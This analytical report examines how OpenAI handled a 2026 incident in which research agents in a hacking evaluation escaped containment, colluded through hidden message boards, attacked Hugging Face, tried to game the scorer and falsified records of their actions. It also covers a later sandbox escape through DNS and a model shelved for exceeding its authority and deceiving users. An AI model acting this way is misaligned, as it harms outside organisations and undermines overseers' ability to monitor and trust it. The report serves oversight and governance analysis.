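OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test consists of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes and switched off some of the safeguards it applies to customers' models, because refusals would hide how well the models could hack. The Hugging Face intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and a research model trained to be highly persistent. The research model powered 95% of the agents, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

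The agents were supposed to work separately. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

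Faulty test questions contributed to this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the experts who built the test had speculated that a few might be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

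Agents with no honest way to pass looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI emphasised their search for solutions. The attack was pointless in either case. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but they wrongly inferred that OpenAI's version of the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

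### Three warnings and a restart

The table shows what OpenAI has disclosed about each warning, and about the alert that finally led it to stop the test.

| Date | What staff saw | Who saw it | How they treated it | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board; agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team, not named | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
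| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network, traced to ExploitGym | On-call responders | A real event that did not require a stop | On-call staff gave advice; the decision-maker is not named |
| 5 July | An outage, then signs of an administrator-level compromise | Incident responders and their leaders | A security incident to contain and repair | Responders took the service offline; OpenAI does not name who approved the restart |
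| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Security responders | Unexpected model behaviour | Responders, who began stopping the test that day |

The May warning came from training runs, which was important because training can strengthen whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI has not disclosed what the team concluded or whom it told. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during the run. The agents that set up a new message board in July came from a model that had trained while an earlier board was in use.

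On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network. On-call staff still advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but signs of hacking may have seemed normal in a hacking test.

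A week later, the agents' heavy activity crashed an internal service. Responders who investigated on 5 July found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the service. This time they acted quickly. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known weakness and, on 6 July, reported it to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

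According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Other responders had found a message board eight days earlier, but that information did not reach the leaders, even though both groups were handling security alerts.

The repair would have made sense against an outside intruder. Security teams grade a vulnerability by what an attacker could do with it, so closing it normally removes the danger. But here the intruder was the model being tested, and OpenAI restarted the test two days later. The model still had what it had learned in training, which repairing a server could not remove. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

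The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The next day OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July was about OpenAI's internal systems, which the agents were also attacking. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to connect it with its own test, and announced the connection on 21 July.

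### Why no launch gate applied

A launch gate controls a release, and nobody had proposed to release the research model, which only a small number of OpenAI's staff used. OpenAI also uses ExploitGym, among other tests, to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so the harm happened while staff were collecting the kind of evidence used in launch decisions.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, has risks that a public release may not. The model may run with fewer safeguards and closer to valuable systems, and there are no customers to complain. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the model did so less than 1% as often with the instructions and software that customers get with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as with the simpler instructions used in research.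 If a gate had covered only the customer version, OpenAI would therefore have assessed a much safer system than the one its researchers were running.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even before release, during development, for a model at the "Critical" level. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that safety experts argued the models may have crossed a level at which OpenAI's policies required a temporary pause in their development. But such a rule takes effect only once someone determines that a model has reached the level, and OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure the kind of ability on which that decision depends. When testing for dangerous abilities, it would be safer to assume from the start that the model might have them.

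A company can also require a review before its own staff use a model, as Anthropic did when it spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of Mythos Preview. Reviewers can ask what a model might reach from inside the company and who will watch it, but they can't anticipate everything. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing, though nothing suggests it was the model that went through the 24-hour review.

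The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which companies' agents had acted against their users' intentions, including escaping from sandboxes and trying to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR information for this work. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect misbehaviour from agents in general, although it describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

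### Whether the warnings fitted existing categories

OpenAI's explanation is that agents can show new forms of behaviour that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It adds that recognising them can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. In this case, the evidence was spread across several kinds of work.

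| Sign | What a specialist might call it | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| A task that no model can solve | A faulty test question | The agent has a reason to cheat |
| Messages between separate agents | An oddity in training | Agents are cooperating without permission |
| Scanning of the network | A security alert | An agent is working outside its task |
| An unauthorised administrator account | A compromised server | The behaviour may return when the test restarts |

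This explanation best fits the May warning. Nothing had crashed, no customer was affected, and a researcher might have seen the messages as a curious trick. OpenAI had separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity, and it has not disclosed whether the May team used either.

The explanation is much weaker for July. An unauthorised administrator account is a very traditional kind of security incident, and OpenAI's staff opened an incident in response. The definition of risk that American federal agencies use already covers accidents and malicious insiders as well as outside attackers. On 5 July, staff had no way to connect the compromise with the model's training, and security engineers could not correct that training by themselves.

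It's also possible that staff understood the warnings but underrated them. An invented example shows how this differs from a failure to combine information. Suppose the chance that a group of agents is escaping control is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Three teams each see a different sign, and each sign is five times as likely if the agents are escaping as if they are not. A team that knows only about its own sign should estimate the chance at

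5 ÷ (5 + 99) ≈ 5%

but someone who knows about all three should estimate it at

(5 × 5 × 5) ÷ (5 × 5 × 5 + 99) ≈ 56%

provided that the signs are independent. Each team might reasonably carry on with its work, although the company as a whole has enough evidence to stop.

Now suppose that one sign is 50 times as likely if the agents are escaping than if they aren't. The team that sees it should put the chance of an escape at 50 ÷ (50 + 99), or about 34%. If that team lets the test continue, the main problem is its standard for stopping, because it could have made the right decision without better communication between teams.

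The June warning looks more like the second case. The responders knew about the scanning, the message board and the connection to ExploitGym, and on-call staff still advised that the test could continue. They may have received many harmless alerts from hacking tests and not known about the unauthorised internet access that another team had seen in May. That would make their decision easier to understand, but they already knew that agents were communicating outside the approved channels.

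OpenAI's wording partly supports this view. The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a post the same day that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting a mistake. It also acknowledged that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs had contributed to the incident.

OpenAI responded to the early warnings on 5 July, but the intrusion still began six days later. An earlier response would not necessarily have prevented it, despite the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If staff had paused the test in June, closed the same weakness and restarted, the result might have been similar. They also needed to ask why the agents had behaved this way and whether the model would do it again.

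Neither explanation fits all three warnings. Unfamiliar categories may explain what happened in May, although OpenAI has published too little to be sure. Underrating the danger is a better explanation for June, and in July the leaders lacked information that other responders already had. OpenAI has not published evidence that anyone continued the test because of commercial pressure or a deadline, but neither investigation set out to find any.

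### OpenAI's revised incident response

In August, OpenAI announced that it was adding rules for misalignment to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The main changes concern who must hear about a warning and who must act:

- **Severity triggers:** staff will have to escalate specified behaviours, such as attempts to get around restrictions or unauthorised coordination between agents. The response will depend on the severity level.
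- **Named owners:** the plan will specify which teams must take part, including security and safety staff.
- **Decision rights:** the plan will make clear who can pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.
- **The 30-minute rule:** after one of the most severe alerts, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

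Triggers of this kind would have given the May team a clear reason to escalate, because both behaviours it observed would be on the list. On 27 June, staff apparently let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, they would have had to prove that the alert was false to continue the test, which they could not have done because the activity was real. But the rule would have helped only if someone had classed the alert as severe, and staff might not have done so if they saw scanning as a normal part of a hacking test.

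Giving teams the power to approve a restart may be the most useful change for a case like the one in July. Stopping the work on 5 July was not enough, because OpenAI resumed it without dealing with the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could have required people from both alignment research and security to agree that the model was safe to run again. It has promised to clarify who approves restarts but has not publicly named the teams that would have to agree. The division of responsibility is especially important now that OpenAI has reorganised its work on severe risks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes.

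OpenAI's timeline for 19 July shows what a pause within half an hour might have prevented. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an important part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The first of these happened at 14:43. If the rule had applied and staff had paused the right activity by 12:33, they would have prevented both. They would have had time even if notifying them had taken another half-hour.

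The rule will also cause unnecessary stops. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests. If it launched 30,000 and the monitors raised one false severe alert for every 10,000 agents, staff would have to investigate three false alerts in each batch and pause the work whenever an investigation took more than 30 minutes. Preventing an intrusion is probably worth these interruptions. But researchers who lose several days of work may press for a narrower definition of "severe", so the company should record how often staff change the definition and who requests each change.

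OpenAI relies heavily on software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents this way, but not the ExploitGym runs. It now requires this monitoring for evaluations and for reinforcement learning whenever the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

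OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. The monitors may do less well on new kinds of misbehaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. However, the agents did not seem to be trying to manipulate their written reasoning, so reading it could still reveal what the record of actions concealed.

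In August, OpenAI was still developing several of these measures, including the severity framework and a tool to end tests automatically if nobody answered an alert. With the tool, a tired person would not have to decide at night whether to stop a test, but someone would still have to decide when it was safe to restart it.

### What the investigations left out

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions in detail but its staff's decisions much less fully. It leaves out the May team's conclusions, the reasons for the advice on 27 June and the approval of the restart. The company wrote that it was still reviewing the "process and operating practices" behind its response. It had hired outside lawyers and security experts, including CrowdStrike, which helped to validate the key findings. A company facing possible legal claims has reason to be careful about publishing how its employees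 made decisions.

The independent investigation could not fill this gap. OpenAI set its scope as 26 June to 13 July, which included two of the three warnings, but the investigators studied the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, so their work does not confirm the company's account of who knew what.

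Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a basic description of the scope and terms. The investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

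The outside researchers also disclosed a conflict: they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outside researchers after future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their findings. Their figures for the scale of the attack are still the best available, and their investigation was much better than having only the company's account.

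Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with inviting the researchers but object that the company, which has its own financial interests, "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They point out that the three researchers had no access to the research model and so could not test how it would behave in other situations. According to The Decoder, METR had called in July for investigators to be able to run the models involved and interview staff. OpenAI's employees did answer the investigators' questions, but the agreed scope did not include how those employees had handled the warnings.

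*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, makes a harsher criticism. It argues that OpenAI avoided discussing its own safety culture, and that a team noticed the unusual communication in May but let training continue, which embedded the problem in the model's weights. The timing in OpenAI's report is consistent with the second claim, but the report does not show that the team had the power to stop the training or understood what continuing it might cause.

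The complaint about safety culture correctly describes what the public doesn't know. Three missed warnings don't prove the culture was careless, because the relevant signals are easy to pick out from the others in hindsight. To judge the culture, an investigator would need the May team's messages, the on-call notes from 27 June and the record of the decision to restart. Comparing the missed warnings with other alerts from the same weeks, including those that led staff to stop a test, would also help.

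### Whether European law covers research testing

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most powerful models to assess and limit the dangers of those models. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents about their incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report. The Commission has asked developers, among other things, whether models can break out of the environments they run in.

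*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The European Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the two companies' replies.

The main legal obstacle is an exemption for research. According to the Huxiu commentary, the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the market. OpenAI never planned to do that with the research model, so its lawyers could argue that no duty had begun.

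Others read the law more broadly. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four interpretations under which the Act covers models used only inside a company, and the objections to them. It pays particular attention to the research exemption because of its complexity. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt just because they use it only internally.

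The Commission has two further arguments in this case. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and took part in the intrusion, so OpenAI can't describe every model involved as a prototype. OpenAI also says it runs such tests to decide which safeguards its released models need, which connects the testing to the products it sells. Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI could reply that the research model caused most of the damage and that the exemption protects such testing. Regulators would also want to avoid discouraging companies from looking for dangerous abilities.

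OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act required this report but might not require one in future cases. If a similar attack involved only an unreleased model, the developer might not have to report it under the Act, even though the victim's losses would be the same.

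## OpenAI's shelved model and who is responsible for catastrophic risk

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, most of the attack came from a research model that the company never meant to release, so no launch gate applied. In September, a launch gate led OpenAI to cancel the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in tests of its conduct. By then, a newspaper had reported that OpenAI no longer had a separate team for catastrophic risk. That autumn, four former employees who had worked on safety publicly criticised the company.

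### The tests and the decision

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and Codex.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model kept to what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions properly. Ray adds that the model was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, and that OpenAI considered its level of deception high.

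The first fault was closely related to an improvement. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Two teams could reach opposite verdicts on such a model. Suppose, for example, that customers give it a million tasks a day.

| | Old version | New version |
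|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 800,000 | 880,000 |
| Tasks in which the model exceeds its authority | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of those that it conceals | 10% | 40% |
| Concealed cases | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Cases that users can see | 9,000 | 18,000 |

A product team would notice 80,000 more completed tasks, while a safety team would notice 20,000 more cases of overstepping. The new version is worse overall if a case of overstepping does more than four times as much harm as an unfinished task. The product team would also underestimate the problem, because the visible cases only double while the concealed ones increase twelvefold. A user who doesn't know that the model exceeded its authority may give it a good rating.

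The press disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults, so it had given up only one version.

### Whether the rule came first

OpenAI already had written rules for dangerous abilities. When the first Astra model reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking, OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. But GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave, which requires a different kind of rule. A filter that stops criminals from hacking with a model doesn't necessarily stop the model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer.

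OpenAI had also shown that it would slow down for safety reasons. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as signs of growing risk. The table shows how its commitments developed.

| Date | Document or decision | Relevance to a model that misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework | Sets thresholds for dangerous abilities |
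| May 2025 | Postmortem on the flattering ChatGPT update | Promises to block launches over deception and unreliability |
| May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework | Includes loss of control among the risks |
| August 2026 | Statement on the pace of development | Announces a two-week pause in some training and puts the largest planned run on hold |
| 28 September 2026 | Guidelines on safety cases for training | Propose structured safety documentation; a framework is still in preparation |
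| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI confirms that it will not release the model |
| 18 November 2026 | *Managing frontier AI risk* | Describes a safety review before each new stage of use |

More than a year before the decision, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to stop a launch, even if users liked the model. It is less clear whether staff had also set a specific pass mark in advance. Jain spoke of a "bar", but the reported results compare the model with its predecessor, and a model can do worse than its predecessor while staying within a fixed limit.

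If each version only has to match the one before it, a badly behaved model also lowers the standard for the next. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. Jackson reports that in simulations it carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It also created fake identities to deceive developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret.

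### The standard OpenAI described in November

*Managing frontier AI risk* is the fullest public account of the standard, but OpenAI published it seven weeks after the decision, so it can't prove which rule staff applied in September. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarizes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards.

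| | Research | Use inside the company | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can reach | An isolated environment with no internet | The internet, staff messages on Slack, source code, internal infrastructure | Customers' tasks and systems |
| Main protection | Isolation and monitoring | The model's own alignment, filters, monitoring | Alignment, filters, investigations after the event |
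| Checks | OpenAI's strongest models try to break out | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model | More alignment tests, automated attacks, outside testers for the most capable models |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model in their daily work, isolation offers little protection, so the model's own conduct matters more. Before this stage, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past Codex work to see how the model tends to behave. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the release.

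GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults would therefore count against using it internally as well as against releasing it. A model that exceeds its authority could do more damage with access to the company's source code than with access to an ordinary customer's account. Jain said in September that development has to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

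OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It has given the most detail about changes to how it contains and monitors its models. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in the system that translates domain names into IP addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours.

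OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers of its systems. The pause was still in force when the company confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. 日本時事新聞 does not connect the two events. The agent's escape was a failure of containment, while the model was reportedly shelved because of its test results.

OpenAI now also has a central system, called the Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher has not built a stop function into the experiment. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so the system would not have shortened the time staff took to decide in September. Two and a half hours is also much longer than the half-hour that OpenAI proposed in August for its most severe alerts, though it's unclear whether staff would have classed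 this alert as severe.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes how the company measures a model's conduct through fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour. Combining these methods makes sense because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary work. But using several methods doesn't by itself show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, the version OpenAI shelved. The most direct evidence would be both models' scores on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, along with what monitoring found when employees used each model.

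### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to The Next Web, senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before its planned share sale.

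OpenAI denied the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web had repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment and later acknowledged that it should have asked.

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular subjects. They disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team. The distinction matters if the old team had people whose main job was to combine findings from different subjects. The Next Web concluded that no single team now held "the whole picture". OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does, at least for the three subjects it named.

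One good reason to place specialists in other teams is that a biologist who works beside the people training a model can raise a problem earlier than one who tests the finished model. But some dangers don't fit within a single subject. The Hugging Face attack involved both hacking and habits that a model had learned in training, and GPT-6.1 Astra's deception doesn't belong specifically to cybersecurity, biology or self-improvement. OpenAI did catch the deception after the reorganisation divided up the old team's work, which suggests that someone was still responsible for models' conduct.

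### The advisory group and the board committee

Two other bodies work across the subjects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional group of company leaders. The group oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

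The Safety Advisory Group therefore sees more than one kind of risk but cannot stop a launch by itself. Under the November arrangements, it "may" review decisions at each stage, so its involvement isn't automatic. It does make the final decision on one matter, which is whether to publish an incident when employees disagree.

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so it is further from the product teams and their deadlines. That distance could make it more willing to challenge the executives, but the committee has to rely on what they choose to report. Jain publicly explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't tell from that whether she made it herself or the leadership accepted a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The difference would matter most if the safety staff wanted to hold a model back and the leadership did not.

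### How frontier frameworks score on risk governance

Many older industries give this responsibility to a risk officer or a central risk function, a department that collects risks from the whole organisation and can report them to the board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI companies' safety frameworks included anything similar. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management.

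The study drew 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against each criterion, with a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. The criteria cover four areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them).

| | Median score | Best score by any company |
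|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, which suggests that companies could improve their frameworks considerably by copying one another. Governance had the widest gap between the median and the best score, perhaps because other industries have already worked out how to do it.

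The twelve companies' median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% because it describes a similar post, its Responsible Scaling Officer, in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The other eight appear to have scored 0%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues argue that such posts help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety, and that many frameworks leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

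Most companies' frameworks also scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks that nobody had listed in advance. All scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, which would make it difficult for a risk officer to enforce a limit.

These scores measure published commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect what companies do in practice. A company could appoint a capable risk officer without mentioning the post in its framework, or describe an impressive post and ignore whoever holds it. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involved judgement. The companies have changed some of the documents since they were scored.

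The criteria also affect the results. SaferAI staff helped develop the model framework behind them, so the scores partly measure how far each company agrees with SaferAI about good risk management. A company whose advisory group does some of a risk officer's work might still earn few points on the criterion for having a risk officer. However, the researchers publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check any they disagree with.

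The scores don't reflect how OpenAI handled its decision in September. Its framework gives a group the main advisory role, but a named executive told the public that a model had failed and would not go on sale. Anthropic scored higher, but its policy did not cover Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and the company restricted the model on other grounds.

A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. This gives executives a reason to keep their commitments, but it may also encourage them to write vague ones. Phrases such as "may consider" leave regulators little to enforce, and it's still unclear what would count as a violation.

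Jackson objects that even a well-run company shouldn't decide alone whether its model is safe enough to release. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but points out that the company has a financial incentive to offer the best model it can. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic after the news, and OpenAI had to explain a missing product the day before its annual developer event. Competitors could respond by releasing their own models sooner. Jackson wants a regulator to assess models and decide whether to allow their release. A regulator would need enough expertise to challenge the companies' tests, but it would not lose customers by refusing a launch.

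### Criticism from former staff

David Robinson led the work on safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches and left after three and a half years. He published his criticism in The Atlantic on 3 October, five days after the company confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care.

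Robinson mainly criticizes the practice of releasing a system and fixing problems as they appear. OpenAI could do this with the flattering ChatGPT update, but autonomous agents leave less time for fixes. Robinson compares them to ransomware gangs that never sleep and could lock up hospitals' computers. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where several independent protections keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He also calls for a new science of controlling such agents and doubts that new laws will be enough.

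OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The events of September support both OpenAI's reply and Robinson's criticism. The company withheld a model before customers could find its faults, and it took much less time to detect the agent that contacted an outside chatbot than it had taken to connect its own test with the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI made many of these improvements only after agents had escaped, which is the pattern Robinson criticises. The layers of protection it described in November are closer to what he recommends.

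OpenAI dismissed three other critics, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. The following week they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say the dismissals left employees unsure how they may work with outside safety organisations.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter says he tried to follow company policy while OpenAI was still developing the rules for such investigations. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email using access an executive had given her for recruiting,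 and says she reported it within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues deny leaking information to the press and write that no one raised a rumoured allegation about a memo to the board with them. Their letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had reasons for the dismissals that the letter doesn't mention. But unclear rules can do damage even if the dismissals were fair. An employee who can't tell whether they are allowed to call an outside evaluator may decide not to, and evaluators depend on such calls to learn which tests and records to ask for.

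The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outsiders and to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The disclosure policy that OpenAI described in November lets any employee propose that the company publish an incident, but it doesn't specify what a researcher may discuss privately with METR before anyone has decided to publish.

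### Keeping strong models inside the company

A company that decides not to release a model can still let its own employees use it. Jackson points out that outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it can keep developing such models without further breaches. He writes that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and that agents targeted outside organisations as a result. In one case, he writes, agents accessed Australian government medical data, and OpenAI seemingly did not tell officials for weeks.

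The case for internal use is strongest when the main danger comes from customers. A company can supervise a few thousand employees much more closely than millions of customers, and it can use the model to find software flaws or study safety in the meantime. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners.

The same reasoning works badly for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done. OpenAI says that moving a model from isolated research to everyday internal use is a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its other models. Restricting such a model to employees would protect customers from it but leave it working on the code and infrastructure of its successors.

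## What the cases have in common and where they differ

OpenAI canceled a launch because of GPT-6.1 Astra's poor test results, but most of the warnings in these eight cases stopped nothing or caused only a brief pause.

| Case | Who raised the concern | Which definition of risk decided | Could anyone stop the work? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Copilot reports | An outside engineer | Security: a flaw must affect someone other than the attacker | Microsoft could; the engineer could only go public | Microsoft closed the reports |
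| OpenAI: flattering ChatGPT update | Some expert testers | Product: ratings and usage | Yes, but managers launched it | Rollback within days; later, tests for flattery and distress |
| OpenAI: Tumbler Ridge account | Some of about a dozen employees | Trust and safety: no "credible and imminent" planning | Management could have told the police; who decided is in dispute | More flexible criteria for telling the police |
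| Anthropic: Mythos Preview | Staff who tested the model | Frontier safety: hacking ability, which the main policy did not cover | Yes, and Anthropic restricted access | A public version with filters two months later |
| xAI: Grok's images | Users and regulators, after launch | xAI's framework covered mass deaths and loss of control | Management could; the safety team's power is unknown | Technical limits within 16 days; still no rule on such images in the framework |
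| Meta: romantic chatbots | Child-safety and policy executives | The minimum in Meta's content standard | Senior executives could | Meta removed the passages on children, then teenagers' access to AI companions |
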